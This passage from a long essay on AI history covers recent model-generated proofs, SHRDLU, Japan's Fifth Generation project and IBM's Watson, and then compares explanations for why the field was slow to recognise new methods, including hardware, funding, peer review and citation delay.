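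| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Incomplete when announced, for lack of a data file | Readable 79-page paper, not yet fully checkable |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Certified | Nobody fully understands the proof; Clay has not decided on the prize |

### The objections that remain

Language models can now do more than contest tricks, and not all of their proofs are minor. The unit distance proof gave mathematicians a technique they could reuse. The objection that the models rely on brute force is partly fair for the Navier–Stokes effort, which used thousands of agents, but less so for Astra's work on the Erdős problems. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, the cheapest of which cost $47, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments.

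The objection that success is limited to certain domains still applies in a narrower form, as it did after AlphaGo, because most subjects have nothing like Lean to check answers. Solving problems is also only part of mathematics. Bloom and Adamczewski note that finding the right question is often harder, and their test does not measure it.

Most mathematicians who complain about the new proofs now object that people don't understand them, and no longer ask whether the model does. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the Riemann proof was correct, but almost everyone had already believed the hypothesis. "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of Chicago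 defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

Some mathematicians have changed what they do. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics in his spare time, still enjoys it and rewrites the models' proofs in simpler and more general forms.

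Another objection is that models succeed mainly where people have already done the groundwork. Experts had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, and the Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official Yang–Mills problem, believes that nobody has done similar groundwork for the other half of the problem, the mass gap. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off", but admits that he might end up sounding foolish.

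## Results that stayed toys: SHRDLU, the Fifth Generation project and Watson

Critics at least partly underestimated every result described so far. By contrast, people admired SHRDLU, Japan's Fifth Generation project and IBM's Watson from the start, but all three led to much less than their admirers expected. SHRDLU and Watson could do what their builders demonstrated, and the Japanese engineers built very fast machines, but problems arose when people tried to build on this work.

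### SHRDLU's table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at MIT, where Seymour Papert supervised his thesis. A user typed sentences in English, and the program moved blocks and pyramids around a simulated table on a screen. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971) reports a vocabulary of 200 words and a response time of 5 to 20 seconds per sentence.

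The sample conversation in the thesis is still impressive. When the user asked for a big red block, the program first moved a green block off it. There were three pyramids, so when told to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it did not understand which one. Later the user asked why it had picked up a green pyramid, and kept asking why. The replies included "to get rid of it", "to clean off the red cube", "to put it on a large green cube" and, at the end, "because you asked me to". The program kept a record of its goals, so it could answer each "why" by going from one goal to the larger goal behind it.

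SHRDLU could also use the scene to interpret an ambiguous sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. The first reading did not fit the scene on the screen, so the program chose the second. Winograd thought that grammar, meaning and reasoning had to work together like this at every stage. He believed machine translation had failed in the 1960s because the computer had no knowledge of what the text was about.

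SHRDLU knew what it was talking about because Winograd had written the knowledge in by hand, mostly as small programs. For example:

- **"Cube"** meant a rectangular object that the hand could move and whose sides were equal.
- **"Big"** meant larger than a fixed size, 200 units in each dimension.
- **To pick something up**, the program had to grasp it and then raise the hand.
- **To make space on a surface**, it had to find an object there, get rid of it and look for space again, repeating this until there was enough room.

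A user could add some knowledge to SHRDLU in English. Once a user had defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program could recognise a steeple and build one. But Winograd warned that this was "a bit deceptive", because it worked only for words that could be defined using concepts the program already had. A user could not add the "face" of a block this way, because a face is part of an object but not an object itself, and allowing for that would have meant changing the program's whole model of the world.

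In his preface, Winograd looked forward to computers that people could instruct as they would a research assistant, a librarian or a secretary. He wrote that his language programs did not depend on blocks and that people had already adapted them to other uses. But he was more cautious than some of his readers. He called the work a small step on a tiny, simplified subject and said that most of what the program knew had to be programmed in.

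### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was among those who studied the thesis. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found that SHRDLU had made some of them optimistic again about the whole field. He thought the thesis was exceptional but did not think its methods would work on a wider subject. He wrote that any such attempt would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

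The size objection also applies to knowledge. If a program stores 100 facts and must find the five that together answer a question, there are about 75 million possible combinations. At a million combinations per second, trying them all takes about 75 seconds. With 1,000 facts, there are about 8.25 trillion combinations, and the search could take 95 days. A computer 1,000 times faster could search only about 390 facts in the same 75 seconds.

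The calculation assumes that the program tries combinations blindly. SHRDLU could usually ignore most of the facts, because Winograd had written its procedures to pick out the relevant ones. Lighthill knew this, and argued that AI programs worked when, and only when, people had put in a great deal of knowledge about one particular problem. The best chess programs, for example, depended on people's rules for judging positions. He therefore saw such successes as discouraging for anyone who wanted a general program.

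Other researchers objected to how Lighthill had divided the field. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but saw little purpose in the work between them, which he called building robots. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that this work had a clear aim of its own: to discover what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointed out that Lighthill was a hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers.

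Lighthill was an outsider, but his forecasts were quite good. He refused to speculate beyond 2000. He reported that people who had studied the work generally believed no highly general system would learn and manage a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none did. He was less accurate about narrower tasks. He wrote that recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s. Those networks had learned from examples, and Lighthill had seen learning programs succeed only on very small problems.

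### Why SHRDLU went no further

Winograd moved to Stanford and worked with Daniel Bobrow on KRL, a computer language for representing knowledge of any kind, which first appeared in 1976. KRL did not lead to a version of SHRDLU that could handle the wider world. One difficulty was that SHRDLU had worked so well because its parts were closely integrated. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with SHRDLU*, lists the mixing of language processing with planning among the program's problems, and notes that it was hard to extract general lessons from the program.

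Winograd came to doubt the whole approach, partly through conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* quotes his later view that successful communication "depends on the real intelligence on the part of the listener", which a computer does not have. In a 1991 essay, *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, he wrote that he had found more truth in the criticisms of AI than in the enthusiastic predictions. By then he was studying how to make computers easier to use, which he had realised was a different problem from getting them to use ordinary language.

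In a 2000 conversation published as *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), Winograd explained why he had chosen to work on blocks. Another researcher was working on airline reservations, which Winograd found dull. Marvin Minsky had suggested children's stories, but Winograd suspected they were not as simple as they looked, and blocks were more concrete. By the time of the interview, he believed that AI lacked the basic science it needed and that this science would have to come from biology.

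He had also noticed that by 2000 dictation programs were up to 90% accurate without any logical understanding of what the speaker meant, because they used statistics and a lot of computing power. His generation had not expected this. When he was a student, people argued about whether a computer could understand speech without full logical understanding of its meaning, and he recalled that nobody at the MIT laboratory had even mentioned statistics. He expected the same approach to succeed at other tasks, one application at a time. Language models that learned from text later held far wider conversations than SHRDLU's, so people reached much of his original goal by a different method.

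### Japan's Fifth Generation project

British AI research continued after Lighthill's report, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in 1982, with much of the urgency coming from Japan. That April, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, designed for reasoning with knowledge rather than for arithmetic. In the United States, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that Japan might dominate computing. The American and British governments soon announced large programmes of their own.

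The Fifth Generation project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, a program might contain the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Cal's grandparent, the computer answers "Ann". The programmer doesn't have to write instructions for finding the answer. SHRDLU had used an early relative of this method.

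Engineers measured the speed of such computers in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. A typical workstation of the period performed about 100,000. The Japanese planners wanted between 100 million and a billion, and hoped to get there by running many processors in parallel. Their goals for the machines included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

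In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, the computer tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere. This is hard to coordinate when hundreds of processors are working on the same problem, so the Japanese team designed a new language, KL1, in which a processor could not go back on its choice of rule. KL1 made parallel programs manageable, but programmers had to write much of the search themselves, which logic programming was supposed to do for them.

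By 1992 the project had spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million, and had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. Their peak speed reached the lower end of the target. A theorem-proving program running on them settled some open questions in algebra. But the project had not produced the kind of translation system its planners had described, and few companies wanted the machines. The ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and paid for two more years of work to make it run on ordinary computers.

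Ordinary computers had caught up because manufacturers could spread the cost of developing a new processor over millions of sales. From the mid-1980s, processor performance rose by about 50% a year, fast enough to overtake a special-purpose machine that started out ten times faster in less than six years. Programmers also learned to translate Prolog into efficient instructions for ordinary processors. American companies that sold special-purpose computers for Lisp, the language in which Winograd wrote SHRDLU, lost most of their market in the late 1980s for the same reasons.

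Faster machines would probably not have saved the project. Going from 100,000 to 100 million inferences per second is a thousandfold increase, which in the earlier example let a blind search handle only about four times as many facts. People also had to supply those facts, and a faster processor would not speed that up. Winograd told Vendelø that the fifth-generation work was "fairly mundane from an intellectual point of view", though he credited the attempt to make it commercially useful.

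The Fifth Generation planners were right that AI would need parallel computing. The ImageNet winners of 2012 trained their network on graphics cards, which do thousands of calculations at once, and later systems have used far more parallel chips. But those cards were cheap because people bought them to play video games, and the network learned its own rules.

### Watson: from quiz show to cancer clinic

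In February 2011 Watson won a televised *Jeopardy!* match with $77,147. Its opponents, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful players, finished with $24,000 and $21,600. The program's builders at IBM, led by David Ferrucci, had combined many different techniques:

1. Analyse the clue to find out what kind of thing it asks for, such as a city or a person.
2. Search a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and list possible answers, often hundreds of them.
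3. Score each answer with more than a hundred tests. One might check whether it is the right kind of thing, and another whether the texts that mention it resemble the clue.
4. Combine the scores into a single estimate of the chance that the answer is right, using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions.
5. Press the buzzer if the best estimate is high enough.

Suppose there are two tests, with weights of 2 and 3, and a constant of −4. An answer that scores 0.9 on the first test and 0.8 on the second has a total of 1.8 + 2.4 − 4 = 0.2. The S-shaped curve used in early neural networks turns this into a probability of 55%. An answer that scores 0.3 on the first test and 0.8 on the second has a total of −1 and a probability of 27%.

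The method could go badly wrong, as when Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle, which is Chicago. Category titles on the show are often loose or playful, so Watson had learned to give them little weight. It gave Toronto a probability of about 14% and would normally not have answered, but the rules of the final round required an answer.

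*Jeopardy!* suited Watson in other ways too. Almost every clue has one short answer, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. They also had thousands of old questions with known answers to train the system. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment rarely has these advantages. The important facts may be scattered through years of notes, experts may disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to learn whether the choice was good.

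IBM announced plans for medical uses of Watson immediately after the match and expected to have products within about two years. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with the company on a system to advise doctors, starting with leukaemia. Four years later the hospital put the project on hold after spending $62 million without using the system to treat patients. By then it had switched to new electronic records software that did not work with the Watson system. University auditors criticised how the hospital had handled the contracts and payments. They did not assess whether the technology worked, so the cancellation is weaker evidence against Watson itself than people often assume.

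A second product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals in several countries. IBM developed it with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors trained it largely on patients they had invented and treatments they preferred. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published details from internal IBM documents, which described some of the system's recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. In one test case, an invented lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Nobody reported that the system had harmed a real patient.

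Most published studies measured how often Watson for Oncology agreed with local doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, its recommendations matched those of specialists in 73% of 638 breast cancer cases, rising to 93% after the specialists reviewed their earlier decisions. In a Chinese study, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer, which Chinese doctors often treat differently from American ones. These figures are little help in judging the system's value, because doctors don't need a system that always agrees with them, and when it disagrees, someone still has to find out who is right. IBM did not publish a trial showing that patients did better when their doctors used it.

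IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that as soon as a computer could do something a little, AI researchers assumed that getting it to do the same thing well was only a matter of technical skill. He thought the second step was usually much larger than the first. Hubert Dreyfus popularised this idea as the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating success at a first step as evidence that the remaining steps are of the same kind. His brother Stuart compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

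By the 1990s Dreyfus thought he had won the argument. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he called the book "a view of a bygone period of history", because the dream of making a computer intelligent by programming it with rules and facts was ending.

SHRDLU fits his argument well. One person could write down everything that mattered about a table of blocks, but nobody could do the same for the world where secretaries and librarians work. Watson fits it too, because winning a quiz and choosing a treatment are different kinds of task, even if both begin with a question in English. The Fifth Generation team made a slightly different mistake. It reached its minimum speed target, but speed was not the main thing translation programs lacked.

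Taken literally, Dreyfus's argument goes too far, because an early success is usually some evidence. Suppose that one new method in ten will eventually work on large problems, that all of these pass a small test, and that half of the other methods pass it too. Out of 100 methods, 10 good ones and 45 bad ones pass, so a pass raises the chance that a method is good only from 10% to 18%. The argument also applies to the network that learned exclusive-or, to TD-Gammon and to GPT-2. Papert had recognised this difficulty in his remark about the Wright brothers. Dreyfus was right that nobody should assume the next step will work, but his argument can't show which methods will fail.

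Different tests would have given better evidence, and people could have run most of them at the time. For SHRDLU, the obvious test was to add a second, unrelated subject and record how long it took. If the second subject took as much work as the first, and connecting the two took further work, then a program that could discuss everyday life was probably out of reach. Winograd wrote that others had adapted his language programs, but his thesis gives no such measurements. Larger versions of GPT-2, by contrast, did better without anyone adding knowledge by hand.

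The Fifth Generation planners could have tested their main assumption, that faster computers would produce better results, before building anything. A computer a thousand times faster does in one second what the old one does in about 17 minutes, so they could have let the best translation program of 1982 run for 17 minutes for every second it normally took. If the translations were no better, a faster machine would not have improved them either.

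Watson needed a test on real patients from hospitals that had not helped train it, in which independent specialists judged recommendations without knowing which came from the machine. Vision researchers ran a comparable check on the ImageNet network when they tried it on object detection, before most of them adopted the method.

Tests like these can also reject a good method too early. Backpropagation scaled badly on parity problems in the 1980s, and temporal-difference learning gave mostly disappointing results in chess in the 1990s, so anyone who applied such tests strictly would have given up on both. Passing such a test is therefore much stronger evidence than failing one, especially if the method might improve with more data or computing power. SHRDLU could not use either, because its knowledge grew only when somebody wrote more of it.

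## Why recognition lagged: the explanations compared

Most computer vision researchers took 28 years to accept neural networks trained by backpropagation, while mathematicians took less than a year to accept that language models could do more than solve contest problems. The table lists all the cases, ending with the three projects that people praised at once.

| Case | Main objection | Deciding test | Recognition lag | Was the objection right? |
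|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | Size: it works only on toy problems | ImageNet contest, 2012 | 28 years | Reasonable until 2012, but wrong |
| TD-Gammon (1992) | Domain: the method suits only backgammon | Atari games, 2013 | 23 years | Wrong about the method, partly right about why backgammon was easy |
| Deep Blue (1997) | Brute force: it teaches researchers nothing | AlphaZero, 2017 (indirect evidence) | None for the victory itself | Mostly right about Deep Blue, wrong about chess |
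| AlphaGo (2016) | Domain: the method suits only games | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | 9 years | Right only where nobody can reliably check the result |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Understanding: it only imitates language | GPT-3 and ChatGPT for some predictions, none for understanding | About 4 years | Several predictions failed; the claim about meaning is unsettled |
| Olympiad proofs (2025) | Domain: the models know only contest tricks | Unit distance proof, 2026 | Under 1 year | Wrong |
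| SHRDLU (1970) | Size: it cannot handle a wider subject | Later work on representing knowledge, 1970s | None | Right |
| Fifth Generation (1982) | Size: faster machines will not supply the missing knowledge | The project's results, 1992 | None | Right |
| Watson (2011) | Domain: a quiz is not a clinic | Use in hospitals, 2012–2022 | None | Right, on the evidence so far |

The lags are rough estimates because someone has to judge when a field accepted a result, and nine hand-picked cases can't show how often critics are right. Still, 47 of the 51 years of combined lag for backpropagation and TD-Gammon passed before anyone ran the deciding test. A good explanation therefore has to account for both why people doubted these results and why the tests came so late.

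### Reasonable caution

The simplest explanation for the doubt is that critics had not yet seen good evidence. If so, they should have changed their minds soon after the evidence arrived, and they usually did. Vision researchers switched to neural networks within about two years of the ImageNet contest, and the Atari results won general acceptance about as quickly. If the critics had just been stubborn, they would have held out for longer. Lighthill was also right to doubt that SHRDLU's methods would work on a wider subject.

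Language models fit this explanation less well. By mid-2022, researchers had been able to study GPT-3 and the scaling law behind it for two years. Yet about half of the language researchers in that year's survey still expected some important problems to require grammatical structures from linguistic theory.

Caution justifies saying that nobody knows whether a method will scale, but it does not justify predicting failure, as many researchers did for large neural networks. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, list several mistaken beliefs that held the field back: that networks with many layers were too unstable to train, that training would get stuck in poor local minima, and that large networks would inevitably memorise their examples.

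The worry about memorising came from a misuse of statistical theory. In that theory, a model with enough adjustable values can fit any set of examples, including their errors. The ImageNet network had about 50 adjustable values per training image, so by this reasoning it should have done badly on new photographs.

Leech and colleagues quote Marvin Minsky telling a presenter that neural networks were "an idea with no future". He and Papert had been more careful in print. In 1969 they gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile, and said researchers should try to confirm or reject it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That seems too harsh for a guess they openly labelled as one, but the guess appeared in a book full of proofs, and readers could easily give it the same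 authority as the proofs.

### Missing hardware and data

Critics could not have seen the deciding evidence much earlier if nobody had a computer that could produce it. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win or lose because of how well it suits the available hardware and software, even when it is not better or worse than other ideas. Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had combined backpropagation with convolutional networks, but deep networks remained unpopular for two more decades.

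Ordinary processors were poorly suited to neural networks because they carry out instructions more or less one at a time and fetch data from memory through a single channel. Running a neural network mostly involves simple multiplications that do not depend on one another. If 1,000 units each receive 1,000 inputs, that takes a million multiplications, and a graphics card can do thousands of them at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, as Hooker recounts, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

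The software of the time also suited other approaches better. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used Lisp and Prolog, which were good for writing logical rules but awkward for building networks. Hooker thinks this partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

Papert was right that better computers did not cause the revival of the 1980s, but that is compatible with Hooker's argument that poor ones delayed the test that mattered, training the ImageNet network. When Papert claimed that the demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run on the computers of 1970, he was talking about tiny experiments such as the exclusive-or. The ImageNet network needed about 48,000 times as many presentations, each involving millions of weights. Hooker puts the improvement in microprocessors between 1980 and 2010 at about a thousandfold, so a job that took a week in 2010 would have taken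 about 19 years in 1980. The ImageNet network would have taken even longer, because an ordinary processor in 2010 could not have trained it in a week.

Data was also scarce. Leech and colleagues point out that the internet made examples much cheaper to collect and label, while the cost of the relevant computation fell by a factor of trillions over fifty years. By comparison, few ideas were missing. Leech and colleagues cite a calculation by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, who started from the best practices of 2011 and wrote complete instructions for training an ImageNet network with 95% accuracy. The instructions fit into 1,032 bits, about 129 characters of plain text, though even instructions this short can take years to find.

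The timing supports this explanation. Researchers began training neural networks on graphics cards in the 2000s, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and the deciding test followed three years later. The Atari system needed far more computation than Tesauro had available in 1992. The lag after AlphaGo lasted nine years partly because DeepSeek's method needed a language model that could already solve some problems, and building one took huge amounts of text and computing power.

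But supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her current example is the capsule network, an alternative to the convolutional network that is meant to cope better with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that AI laboratories now use. Developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so nobody is likely to build one just to test capsule networks.

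In two of the cases, the idea did get its own hardware. IBM paid for special chess chips because beating the world champion would bring prestige, and the Japanese government paid for machines designed around logic programming. Deep Blue won its match and the Japanese machines were very fast, but neither design had much influence on later AI. Suitable hardware lets people test an idea but can't make up for the idea's other weaknesses.

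### Money and authority

Researchers also need money to run a test, and they may have to compete with their rivals for it. Olazaran, whose thesis on neural networks draws on interviews with participants, argues that scientists can always reinterpret a result, so evidence alone never ends a dispute. In his view, a dispute ends when one side has won over so many researchers, funders and institutions that the other can no longer compete.

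Frank Rosenblatt lost the competition for money. His main supporter was the US Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, told Olazaran that in the 1960s the office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt never got that much, and Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also abandoned neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966.

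It is less clear that more money would have changed the outcome. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Denicoff thought it was "too easy an answer" to assume that more money would have brought more progress. Both men were speaking about twenty years later and defending their own office's decisions. But the researchers had tried and failed to find a good way to train networks with several layers, so the funders had a technical reason to hesitate.

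Paul Werbos's experience is better evidence that hostility caused delay. He described backpropagation in 1974, but Olazaran found that he met considerable resistance to using it in neural networks, and he was too isolated to overcome it. A less hostile field might have started work on the method up to twelve years earlier. The result would then have come sooner, but the deciding test probably would not have, because the computers and labelled photographs would still have been missing.

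In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official history, in which researchers had to abandon neural networks because progress was impossible, was itself a result of rule-based AI's rise and acceptance as the legitimate approach. This is plausible, and it would explain why so many people remembered the theorems in *Perceptrons* as broader than they were.

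His general theory is harder to accept. He holds that one side's technical superiority results from the end of the dispute, and so cannot be what ended it. By that rule, no experiment could ever change people's minds. But vision researchers changed theirs after a neural network beat the next best system by 11 percentage points, without any change in who ran the field.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, quantitatively tested the influence of powerful scientists by studying what happened to a research area after a leading scientist died early. Such deaths are close to a natural experiment because they remove a dominant figure at a time usually unrelated to the state of the research.

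A working version of the study covered 452 eminent life scientists. After one of them died, the scientist's collaborators published far less in the area, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more on average. The additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and many were by newcomers to the area. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive, and that leading scientists hold on to their position a bit too long.

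The effect is real but modest, at about nine extra papers for every hundred, and may differ in computer science. It also doesn't fit the history of neural networks. Minsky and Papert both died in 2016, after most vision researchers had adopted the method the two had doubted. Rosenblatt, the best-known advocate of neural networks, died much earlier, in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday in 1971.

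Competition explains even less in the other cases. TD-Gammon's best-known critics, Pollack and Blair, called it a tremendous success. AlphaGo's critics had much less money and influence than DeepMind and could not have held back its research.

### Reviewers and new ideas

Reviewers can delay an idea by rejecting work that looks unfamiliar, even if they don't belong to a rival camp. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan looked for signs of this in research articles from 2001 in every field. They checked whether each article's reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. They scored an article as more novel if it made more of these combinations, or if the journals had little in common.

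The most novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely to reach the top 1% in the long run. They also tended to appear in journals with lower citation rates than expected. This looks like delayed recognition, but the study covers only published papers, so it can't show what reviewers rejected.

A new combination of journals is also a crude sign of a new idea. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, applied a similar measure to the health sciences. Papers that used deep learning made fewer new combinations than other papers, but they had more citations on average and a wider spread between hits and failures. These papers would therefore have scored lower on originality just as deep learning was changing how scientists worked.

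AI conferences have tested their reviewers more directly. For the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees review the same random sample of about 10% of submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%, compared with the roughly 36% expected if both had picked papers at random. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, though with so few accepted papers the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to just over 60%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, a second review would again have changed about half of the accepted list.

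Cortes and Lawrence then checked how often other researchers had cited the papers after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best. The low correlation for accepted papers is partly to be expected, because their scores were all fairly high and so varied less.

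These findings suggest that reviewers are unreliable, but unreliable reviewers do not cause long delays. If a good paper has a 50% chance at each conference and the decisions are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of being accepted within three submissions. A prejudice that most reviewers share is much more harmful, because the paper is then rejected everywhere for the same reason. Cortes and Lawrence also make this point, and warn against trying to make reviewers agree at any cost.

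The best-known rejection in modern AI did little to delay recognition of the work. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google submitted a paper on word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. ICLR, then a new conference, rejected the paper, although Mikolov later recalled that the conference accepted about 70% of submissions that year. NeurIPS accepted a follow-up paper within months, researchers quickly adopted the method, and in 2023 NeurIPS gave the follow-up an award for its lasting influence. The rejection of LeCun's paper by a vision conference in about 2012 is more worrying. The conference rejected it because it used neural networks, and the same complaint would have applied to every other paper that used them.

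### Papers that other scientists cite late

Citation records offer another way to measure delay. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied papers that scientists ignore for years and then suddenly start citing. Their measure, the beauty coefficient, compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its year of publication to its peak year:

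*B* = sum, from *t* = 0 to *t*<sub>m</sub>, of (*ℓ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / max(1, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, *ℓ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the height of the line in that year, and *t*<sub>m</sub> is the peak year. The divisor max(1, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the number of citations, or 1 if there were none, so early citations reduce the total. If a paper has no citations until a peak of 20 in year 4, the line's height is 5, 10 and 15 in years 1 to 3, and *B* is 30. If the same peak comes in year 10, *B* is 90. If citations follow the line, *B* is 0.

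Ke and colleagues calculated this score for more than 22 million papers. The highest, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations rose sharply in 2002. They found that delays varied continuously, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline, which suggests that many papers go unrecognised until researchers in another field find a use for them.

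How rare such papers seem depends on the definition used. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counted 989,205 physics papers that nobody had cited for five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) used a different definition, which allowed a few early citations, and put the chance of late recognition at about one in a thousand. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users of the beauty coefficient still have to choose the score at which a paper counts as a sleeping beauty.

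Backpropagation was never a sleeping beauty. By 1990 nearly all computer researchers had heard of neural networks, and the number of publications on them had grown tenfold in a decade, according to figures quoted in Sam Work's *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). Vision researchers knew about the method and chose not to use it. Total citations can't reveal that kind of delay, because a paper may be famous in one field while another field rejects its method. The finding about other disciplines fits better, since psychologists had helped to develop the method and its most convincing use was eventually in recognising photographs.

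### The AI effect and earlier hype

Critics may also resist a result because they dislike what it implies about people. In a 2023 series of experiments on the AI effect, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin had some participants read about advances in AI and others read about something else. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human qualities, such as morality and personality, as more essential to being human.

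This is good evidence that people shift their idea of what makes humans special. But the participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, and nobody asked them to judge a research result. Experts who know how a system works may react differently.

The AI effect best explains the response to Deep Blue. Everyone accepted the victory immediately, but critics such as Hofstadter decided that chess required less thought than they had believed. The effect may also help prolong the dispute over whether language models understand. It does not explain slow adoption well, because people can use a method without admiring it. In 2022, many language researchers were already working with large models while denying that such models understood anything.

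Disappointment with earlier promises probably slowed adoption more. Work recounts that companies in the 1990s associated AI with exaggeration and poor results, so people had to drop the name to make its methods acceptable. His evidence on researchers' attitudes is limited because he interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers in 2016, found some of them through other interviewees, and was mainly interested in the relationship between universities and companies. But the history of neural networks fits the pattern. Minsky and Papert wrote partly in reaction to the publicity around the perceptron, and interest fell again in the 1990s after backpropagation had failed to meet its advocates' expectations.

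Such suspicion is hard to separate from reasonable caution, because someone who has seen many promises fail has good reason to doubt the next one. It becomes a mistake when people use one bad claim to dismiss everything similar. Some commentators did this after OpenAI's false announcement about the Erdős problems. Less than three months later, two amateurs used one of the company's models to solve an Erdős problem.

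### Why a shared benchmark helped in vision

People can argue for years about what a deciding test showed. Vision researchers took only about two years to agree, largely because they already had an agreed way to compare methods. Leech and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, the common task framework, in which competitors work on the same task and organisers score them on data the competitors ideally have not seen.

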